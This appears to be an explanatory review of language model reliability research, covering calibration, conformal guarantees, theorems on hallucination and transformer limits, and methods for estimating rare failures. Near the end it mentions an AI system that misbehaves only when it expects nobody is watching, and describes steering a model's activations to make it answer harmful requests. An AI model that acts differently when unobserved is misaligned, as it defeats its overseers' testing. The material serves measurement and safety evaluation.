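| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

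Forecasts made before any work began had slightly higher AUROCs, ranging from 0.53 to 0.64, but the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing model overconfident. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2 Codex it lowered the forecasts for good and bad solutions about equally. Ordinary statistical recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt cut it only to 0.30. But recalibration cannot raise an AUROC of 0.58, so the resulting forecasts are close to model A's, which are accurate on average but give little help in finding the failures.

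Overconfidence also leads to bad decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that each model could do about half of them. The models chose roughly rationally given their own forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more after seeing some of their own failures, mainly by accepting fewer contracts rather than choosing better ones.

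Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded a small agent at every step of simulated household tasks according to how well its confidence matched the final outcome. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its task success did not drop. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which a supervisor needs when deciding whether to interrupt a run.

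### Answering more or erring less

A model with some discrimination can make fewer errors by declining the questions it is least confident about. If model B answers only when it is 90% confident, it answers 75% of questions and gets 10% of those wrong, compared with 30% when it answers everything. Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives a risk-coverage curve. Model A's curve is flat because its confidence doesn't help it choose which questions to decline.

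The best point on the curve depends on how much harm an error does. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero when it launched in November 2025. In the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

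Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. When it does not answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models do so only 4% of the time. A model with the same 4% rate that got only 50% of the questions right would get 2% wrong and have a net score of 48, well below Fable's. It would still be the better choice for a user if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

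### Conformal prediction with 100 cases

Choosing a confidence threshold by eye gives no guarantee about future errors. Conformal prediction does give one, and it works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. For a multiple-choice test, the procedure has three steps:

1. Take n held-out questions with known answers. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so that a high score means the model was surprised.
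2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cutoff.
3. For each new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 100 questions and α = 10%, the position is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91. Suppose the 91st score is 0.85. The procedure then returns every option the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives the four options 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the user gets the first two, but with 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%, the user gets all four.

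The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the held-out questions with the new one would not change their joint distribution. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. It falls at or below the cutoff with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. In general, if no scores are tied:

1 − α ≤ P(the returned set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

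This probability averages over possible sets of held-out questions as well as over new questions. For a particular set of 100, the true coverage may be above or below 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points across sets. The number of held-out questions also limits how strong the guarantee can be. For α = 0.5%, the position would be 101, but there are only 100 scores, so the procedure has to return every option.

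### Removing doubtful claims

Free text has no short list of options to return, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, make the answer less specific instead. This is like returning a larger set, because "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is compatible with more possible birthplaces than a statement naming the farm.

Their method splits an answer into separate claims and scores each by how many of five alternative answers from the same model also contain it. Suppose an answer makes four claims, with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim with a score of 2 is false. Keeping only claims that score at least 3 removes the false one, and 3 is the lowest threshold that does. The method finds this threshold for each held-out answer and applies the conformal rule to them all. With 50 held-out answers and α = 20%, it uses the 41st-lowest threshold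 to filter new answers.

For short biographies written by GPT-4, removing about half of the claims this way raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. Mohri and Hashimoto checked only 50 answers per dataset. When they repeatedly used half of these answers to set the threshold and the other half to test it, the measured share had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

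Filtering is harder for a chain of reasoning because removing one step can leave later steps unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining steps are still supported.

### Declining questions to meet an error target

Conformal risk control replaces "the set contains the right answer" with any loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses it to decide when a model should decline to answer. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or a refusal. The rule is to choose the lowest confidence threshold at which:

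(wrong answers among the n held-out questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 100 held-out questions and a target of 5%, the model may answer at most four of them wrongly, since 5/101 is just under 5%. The expected rate of wrong answers on new questions is then at most 5%. This rate counts every question asked, including those the model doesn't answer, so a model that answers only 20 questions in 100 and gets four wrong meets the target even though a fifth of its answers are false.

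A user may prefer to limit the error rate among the answers the model does give. Kotte (2026) shows in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* how many refusals this requires. If a model gets a share μ of all questions wrong, it must decline at least:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model that is wrong 30% of the time must decline at least 26.3% of questions to bring the error rate among its answers down to 5%. This minimum assumes that it declines only questions it would have got wrong, which leaves 3.7 errors among 73.7 answers for every 100 questions. Real confidence scores also reject some right answers, so the model has to decline more. *IntroConformal* (2026) found the same trade-off in tests on image-reading models, where measured risk stayed below the target but stricter targets led to more refusals.

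None of these methods guarantees a useful answer. A conformal filter can meet its target by removing every claim, and a risk-control rule can meet its own by declining every question.

The guarantees are also averages over cases. If nine-tenths of the questions are easy, 90% coverage could mean 95% on the easy questions and 45% on the hard ones. A user who mostly asks hard questions would then get coverage close to 45%. That user's mix of questions also breaks exchangeability, as does any change in the questions or the model after calibration.

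### Guarantees for a sequence of steps

Agents also break exchangeability, because each action changes what the agent sees next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that standard conformal methods do not directly cover the resulting histories, and that good calibration at each step does not ensure good calibration for the whole run. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how often errors occur in the same run.

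The Bonferroni bound allows for the worst case by adding up the steps' error rates. To keep the total at or below 10% over ten steps, each step can have an error rate of at most 1%, which requires at least 99 calibration cases per step. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) starts from this bound and measures how often errors at different steps coincide, because the sum overstates the risk when they do. The bound holds for any dependence between errors, provided that each step's error rate holds in the conditions that earlier steps create.

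Another option is to treat a whole run as one case. Fresh runs on tasks from the same source can be exchangeable even though the steps within them are not. A hundred complete runs would then support a guarantee about the final result, but not a decision about whether to stop a run halfway.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a model calibrated while answering alone loses its coverage guarantee once it reads other agents' answers.

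### Must a calibrated model make false statements?

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that one kind of calibration can itself cause errors. This kind concerns the probabilities with which a model generates statements, not the confidence it reports. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in natural text.

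The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch, which no rule can predict. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of how often new text will contain a fact that the training data lack. Alan Turing devised this estimate. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of them are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it generates are false. Under a regularity condition, which roughly requires that no unseen statement is far more likely than the others, the following holds with at least 99% probability over training sets of n documents:

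false statement rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model trains on a million documents, 20% of the facts in them appear only once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact. The last two terms of the bound are then 0.03 and 0.7 percentage points, so at least 19% of the model's statements of this kind are false. The bound does not imply errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about books that many documents mention.

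Experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the general relationship between false statements, facts seen once and miscalibration. The size of each effect varied considerably between models and datasets, so the formula predicts a particular model's error rate poorly.

### Guessing, declining and looking things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to models that receive questions and can say "I don't know". They also argued that false statements persist after further training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

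"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and scoring a correct answer as 1 point, declining to answer as 0, and a wrong answer as −t/(1 − t). At t = 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so declining is better. If the chance of being right is 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so answering is better.

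The arithmetic proves that ordinary grading favours guessing, but not that this incentive causes most of the false statements in current models. Training experiments make that explanation more plausible. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

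Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements are not inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer what they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, provided the database was correct. The theorem still holds because such a program does not reproduce the distribution of natural text, which makes its miscalibration term large. Its stated confidence could nevertheless be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense.

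Search also reduces how many questions a model must decline to meet an error target. If search lowers a model's error rate from 30% to 10%, the minimum share of questions it must decline to keep errors at 5% of its answers falls from 26% to about 5%.

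## What can be proved about the tasks a language model can do?

The theorems on false statements concern facts that no rule can predict. Other theorems cover problems that follow rules, such as equations and puzzles, and establish which ones a language model can solve at all.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the list of numbers that represents each token, using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. An expressive-power theorem settles whether any setting of the weights solves every instance of a problem, however long. A positive theorem guarantees that such weights exist, although training may never find them. If the theorem is negative, no amount of training can produce a model that solves every instance, but a model may still fail on only one input in a million, or only at lengths that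 nobody uses.

### Circuit depth

Theorists describe a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine several inputs into one output. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of rounds the computation takes if each gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 rounds, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten.

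A transformer processes all tokens of a prompt in parallel, and a longer prompt does not give it more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer answering in one pass can therefore solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These problems can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate can count how many of its inputs are 1.

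The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the model have about log n bits when the input has n tokens. This limit on precision matters because earlier papers that allowed infinitely precise numbers concluded that transformers can compute anything a computer can. Real models use a fixed number of bits, which is even more restrictive on very long inputs.

The tasks that the theorem rules out depend on conjectures that most experts accept but nobody has proved. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length. If P is larger than TC⁰, no one-pass transformer can solve all systems of linear equations, or decide for every grammar and string whether the grammar can produce the string.

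### Tracking five cups

Five cups start in the order ABCDE, and a list of moves rearranges them. The first move swaps the first two cups and also the last two, giving BACED. The second puts the first cup in third place, giving ACBED. The third repeats the first move, giving CABDE. If every move consists of an even number of swaps, there are 60 possible moves and 60 possible arrangements.

A model that writes down the arrangement after each move needs only the latest arrangement and the next move to continue. A model that answers in one pass has to combine the moves inside its layers. It can combine them in pairs, since two moves in a row amount to a single rearrangement, but n moves then take about log₂ n rounds. A long enough list therefore needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can provide. If a standard conjecture holds, no other method lets a fixed number of layers handle lists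 of every length.

For lists of limited length, a fixed number of layers can be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that some transformer with the following number of layers can track any list of up to n moves:

layers = 4 × (log₂ n, rounded up) + 5

By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 moves and 80 layers for about 262,000. The paper gives 107 and 440,000 moves because it leaves out the rounding.

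### Adding written steps

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the information passes through all the layers again, which lets the model do more computation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Problems within reach |
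|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | At least every problem that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The second row is a later result, stricter than the limit in the 2023 paper. The positive results assume slightly idealised attention and a small change to how the layers rescale their numbers. They can also be impractical, since n² steps on an input of 10,000 tokens would mean writing 100 million tokens.

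### Asking for the profession of John's mother

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit that does not depend on any conjecture but applies only to a single attention layer. Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. Imagine that three people each hold one part of this prompt. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other.

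Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen, so her message has to cover everyone on her list. With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye's message is shorter, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which list is correct.

An attention layer faces the same problem, because it looks up John's mother and the professions at the same time. The layer computes weighted averages over the tokens. Faye's tokens contribute d numbers plus a total weight to each average, with p bits for each number. If the layer has H attention heads, each computing its own average, it must fail on some prompts when:

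n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right-hand side is 66,048 bits. For a list of 5,400 people, the left-hand side is larger. For 10,000 people, the theorem implies that the layer gets at least 16% of random cases wrong.

A second layer removes the obstacle, since the first can find Helen and the second can look up Helen's profession. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to deeper models, again without any conjecture. For any fixed number of layers L, they constructed a chain of L lookups that L layers of limited size cannot complete on long enough prompts. One more layer makes the task easy, and so does writing down each intermediate result. But the proof only takes effect on prompts of n tokens when:

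H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

For two layers of the size above, n would have to be at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. The theorem shows that depth matters, but it doesn't limit what two such layers can do with any prompt a person could write.

### What training finds

In experiments for the 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million shuffles like the one with the cups, without written steps. To track twice as many moves, a model needed about five more layers, close to the four in the formula. Making the layers wider helped far less. In models with six layers, doubling the width let them track only about seven more moves.

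Those experiments measured average success, whereas most negative theorems concern the worst case. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the best average accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. For long random shuffles of the cups, this ceiling is practically 1/60, the same as guessing. Like the results about TC⁰, this result depends on an unproved conjecture.

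He and colleagues trained small transformers to write down each arrangement, and the models were right every time on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler just before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models trained to answer in one pass could track about the first 30 moves with four layers and about the first 110 with eight.

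Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. For a different set of 60 moves, a circuit of fixed depth can handle lists of any length, but the trained one-pass models were right on only a quarter of 128-move lists. Models trained to skip some of the written arrangements did no better than guessing, even though one pass can easily combine a few moves.

The results for larger models test the theory less strongly. He and colleagues described the task in words to Qwen3-32B, which got 62% of four-move lists right when it could write out its reasoning. Without reasoning, no Qwen3 model they tested exceeded 3%, even on four moves and on sets of moves that a shallow circuit can handle. The theorem predicts neither failure. It also does not explain why Qwen3-32B's accuracy with full reasoning fell to 29% on eight moves, since written steps are enough in principle for a list of any length.

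### Inputs longer than those in training

A model may learn a method that works on inputs of the lengths it saw in training but fails on longer ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies which methods still work on longer inputs, using an idealised model called a Limit Transformer.

Suppose Alice holds the first half of an input and Bob the second half, with N symbols each. Under the paper's conditions, Alice has to send Bob only C × log N bits for him to complete a Limit Transformer's computation on his half, where C depends on the model but not on N. Checking whether two strings of 0s and 1s are identical requires far more communication, because Bob needs all N of Alice's bits. Doubling N from 500 to 1,000 doubles the number of bits needed for this check, but adds only C bits to Alice's message for the transformer if the logarithm is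 base 2. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a transformer that learned to compare short strings to keep working on much longer ones.

The framework assumes an idealised form of training, so experiments are needed to show how well it applies to real models. The paper's tests on simple algorithmic tasks broadly matched its predictions about which tasks models could generalise to longer inputs. The cup experiments do not test these predictions, because the models had trained on lists as long as those in the test.

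### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before answering, fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that could be made larger one piece at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

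The models had to list every move without using tools, and a simulator checked the lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. In Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight or nine disks. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be hitting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

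*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the test counted every failure against the models. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long answers short. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves and would take over 300,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves instead, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate.

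The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version. The models still failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Output limits are a poor explanation for the failures at eight disks, because 255 moves take about 2,550 tokens and the models had up to 64,000. The models typically made their first illegal move around move 40.

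Simple arithmetic explains part of the collapse. A puzzle with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and squares the chance of getting them all right. If every move has a 99% chance of being right, a model solves five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and nine disks less than 1% of the time. This can't be the full explanation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but within 50 moves with twelve.

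Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, so the length of each answer was not the main problem. In River Crossing, though, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which few sequences of moves can solve, so the number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty.

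*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) then completed Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked for one move at a time, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, votes are independent and all wrong votes agree. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then:

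1 / (1 + 99^k)

The system would complete all the moves without an error about 34% of the time with k = 3 and about 99% of the time with k = 4.

The Apple experiments therefore show that the models of early 2025 made mistakes when carrying out long procedures by hand. They do not show a fundamental limit on what language models can do. The theorems do not imply such a limit for Tower of Hanoi either, because each move is easy to work out once the model has written down the position of the disks.

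### Models with long reasoning, tools and proof checkers

The TC⁰ theorem limits a single pass through a fixed network. Current systems make thousands of passes while they reason, and they can run programs that take billions of steps. When a proof checker can recognise a correct proof, they also need only one success in many attempts. Systems with these abilities have solved open mathematical problems, including the nine geometry conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled. These results are consistent with the theorem, but they show that it does little to limit a complete system.

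A worst-case theorem also cannot provide a model's failure rate on a task, which has to be found by testing. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is probably too hard for any efficient program in the worst case, yet Peng and colleagues point out that existing programs handle very large formulas in practice. Conversely, capable models failed on Tower of Hanoi, even though the procedure for solving it is simple.

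The limits matter more for parts of a system that answer in one pass, such as a filter that screens messages or a model that grades another model's reasoning. He and colleagues explain that a one-pass grader can check a long list of cup arrangements if it includes every step, because the grader can compare all neighbouring lines at once. If the grader is given only the final arrangement, it has to work out the whole shuffle itself, which it cannot do reliably in one pass if the shuffle is long.

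## How can failures too rare to see in testing be estimated?

Suppose a company runs 300 realistic tests to check whether its customer-service agent ever sends one customer's data to another, and finds no leaks. If the agent leaks data once in 10,000 uses, 300 tests will miss the problem 97% of the time, but a million uses will produce about 100 leaks.

Testing that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Lowering that limit takes either many more tests or further assumptions about where and how failures occur.

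### The rule of three

If every run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
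|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If none of n test runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 4.6/n for 99% confidence. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. If one run fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs nearly 60% more runs to establish the same bound.

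The rule assumes that the runs follow the operational profile, that they are independent and that the tester notices every failure. If the 300 runs are 30 requests repeated ten times each, and repeats always give the same result, the bound is about 10%. If the tester misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

### What a prior adds to a clean record

After n clean runs, a Bayesian tester who started with all failure rates equally likely also gets a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

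Other priors can lead to very different conclusions:

| Belief before testing | 95% upper bound after 300 clean runs |
|---|---|
| All failure rates equally likely | 0.99% |
| Beta(½, ½), which favours rates near 0 and 1 | 0.64% |
| 50% chance of no failures ever, otherwise all rates equally likely | 0 |
| 50% chance of no failures ever, otherwise a rate of 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bound of zero comes mostly from the prior, so it doesn't prove that the agent never fails. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester who thinks that a faulty agent could have any failure rate is 99.7% sure that the agent never fails, because most of those rates would have caused a failure by then. A tester who thinks that a faulty agent would fail 0.1% of the time is only 57% sure, because such an agent has a 74% chance of passing all 300 runs.

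We can reasonably believe that a short program may be perfect, but that belief is harder to justify for a language model, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the software excludes the least likely tokens, every possible text, including harmful text, has some chance of appearing.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

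Fixing faults during the test does not help enough. In data from a command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fix tends to remove a rarer fault and improve reliability by less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long failure-free period would rule that out.

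Engineers also cannot test software under extra strain and extrapolate back to normal use, as they might with a metal part. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails on particular combinations of events, not when some measurable stress becomes too great. They also considered evidence from backup systems and good engineering practice, but concluded that even all the evidence together could not establish ultra-high reliability for complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recognises the same difficulty, although it recommends statistical testing for its most critical software.

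Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit in the 1993 argument depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can collect. They rejected the view of many later writers that the argument set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checker recognises failures. For example, three million test conversations with a language model may be affordable, but if an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms, which somebody has to examine before calling the test clean.

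### Testing the risky cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by choosing failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then correcting for the difference. Let π(x) be the share of request x in actual use, q(x) its share in the test, and F(x) 1 if the agent fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n tests is:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over tests of F(x) × π(x)/q(x)

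If a request is 1,000 times as common in the test as in use, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This weighting gives the correct failure rate on average, because multiplying a request's probability in the test, q(x), by the weight π(x)/q(x) gives its probability in use, π(x). It works only if every request that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

Suppose one request in 10,000 asks the agent to merge two customer accounts, the agent leaks data on 20% of these, and it never leaks data otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.002%, and 1,000 ordinary tests would show no leaks 98% of the time. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 tests merge requests, about 100 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002%, the true rate. Its standard error is about 10% of the estimate.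 Ordinary sampling would need about 5.5 million tests to be as precise.

Importance sampling measures a known weakness very efficiently but provides little protection against an unknown one. Suppose that the agent also leaks data on one in 10,000 of all other requests, for a reason nobody suspects. The true failure rate is then six times as high, but the 500 tests of other requests have a 95% chance of missing the problem. The estimate therefore usually stays near 0.002%, with the same small standard error. By the rule of three, 500 clean tests show only that the failure rate on other requests is below 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate.

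Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, estimated rare failure rates by testing more of the inputs on which a model was likely to fail. They turned school arithmetic problems into templates with about 100,000 versions each, by varying the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily around particular values. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. They first tested random versions, then repeatedly identified the values that failures had in common and chose those values more often in the next round. They used importance weights to correct for this uneven sampling and estimate the failure rate over all versions.

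In the best case, this method took 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. It also separated models that looked equally good, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on the same template. But the method learns only from failures it has already found, and Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. Despite the title, most of the failure rates they report are closer to one in 1,000 or 10,000 than to the one in 100,000 that "five nines" (99.999%) implies.

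### Estimating probabilities down to one in a billion

Some failures are so rare that even a targeted search may not find one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how to estimate their probability with limited computing. The problem has three parts: a model M, a precisely defined distribution D of inputs x, and a test C that equals 1 if an output has the property of interest. The task is to estimate:

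P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of the problem, using transformers with one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial models. The inputs were strings of tokens, such as Python code fragments or English words, each drawn independently at random. The rare event was the model giving a particular token the highest score as the next token. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

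Two methods use importance sampling. One treats each position separately, measuring how much each input token tends to raise the target's score and drawing helpful tokens more often. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target score, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate the probability that the target scores highest. The more complex method splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share in which the target scores highest. The estimate is accurate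 only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Both importance-sampling methods did better than both activation methods. Treating positions separately worked best on the smaller models, while the random walk worked best on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

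Wu and Hilton still see promise in using activations, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but the string's probability is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, because the outputs behave as if they were random.

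In *Probabilistic Methods*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since called for more research on two open questions: whether new methods can do better on Wu and Hilton's tests, and whether they can help find the contexts in which an AI system would behave maliciously. A system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where it expects nobody to notice, so ordinary tests would not catch it.

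### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

In Wu and Hilton's setting, only the input is random. A deployed model also samples its output tokens at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which AISI helped fund, estimates the probability of a harmful answer separately for each request.

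Researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, 10,000 times each. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To avoid so many runs, Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model. They measure the average difference in the model's activations between harmful and harmless examples, then add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes. The unsafe version produces harmful answers much more often, so they weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

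The estimates varied greatly with wording. For one request, the small model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 19%. A low estimate for a single wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk from a whole topic is low.

The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single requests to models that do not reason before answering. They checked its estimates against rates measured from 10,000 samples, which are too few to confirm the smallest estimates, some of them below one in a billion. The judge's mistakes also limit precision. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a request that produces a harmful answer one time in 10,000 will appear to do so 11 times as often.

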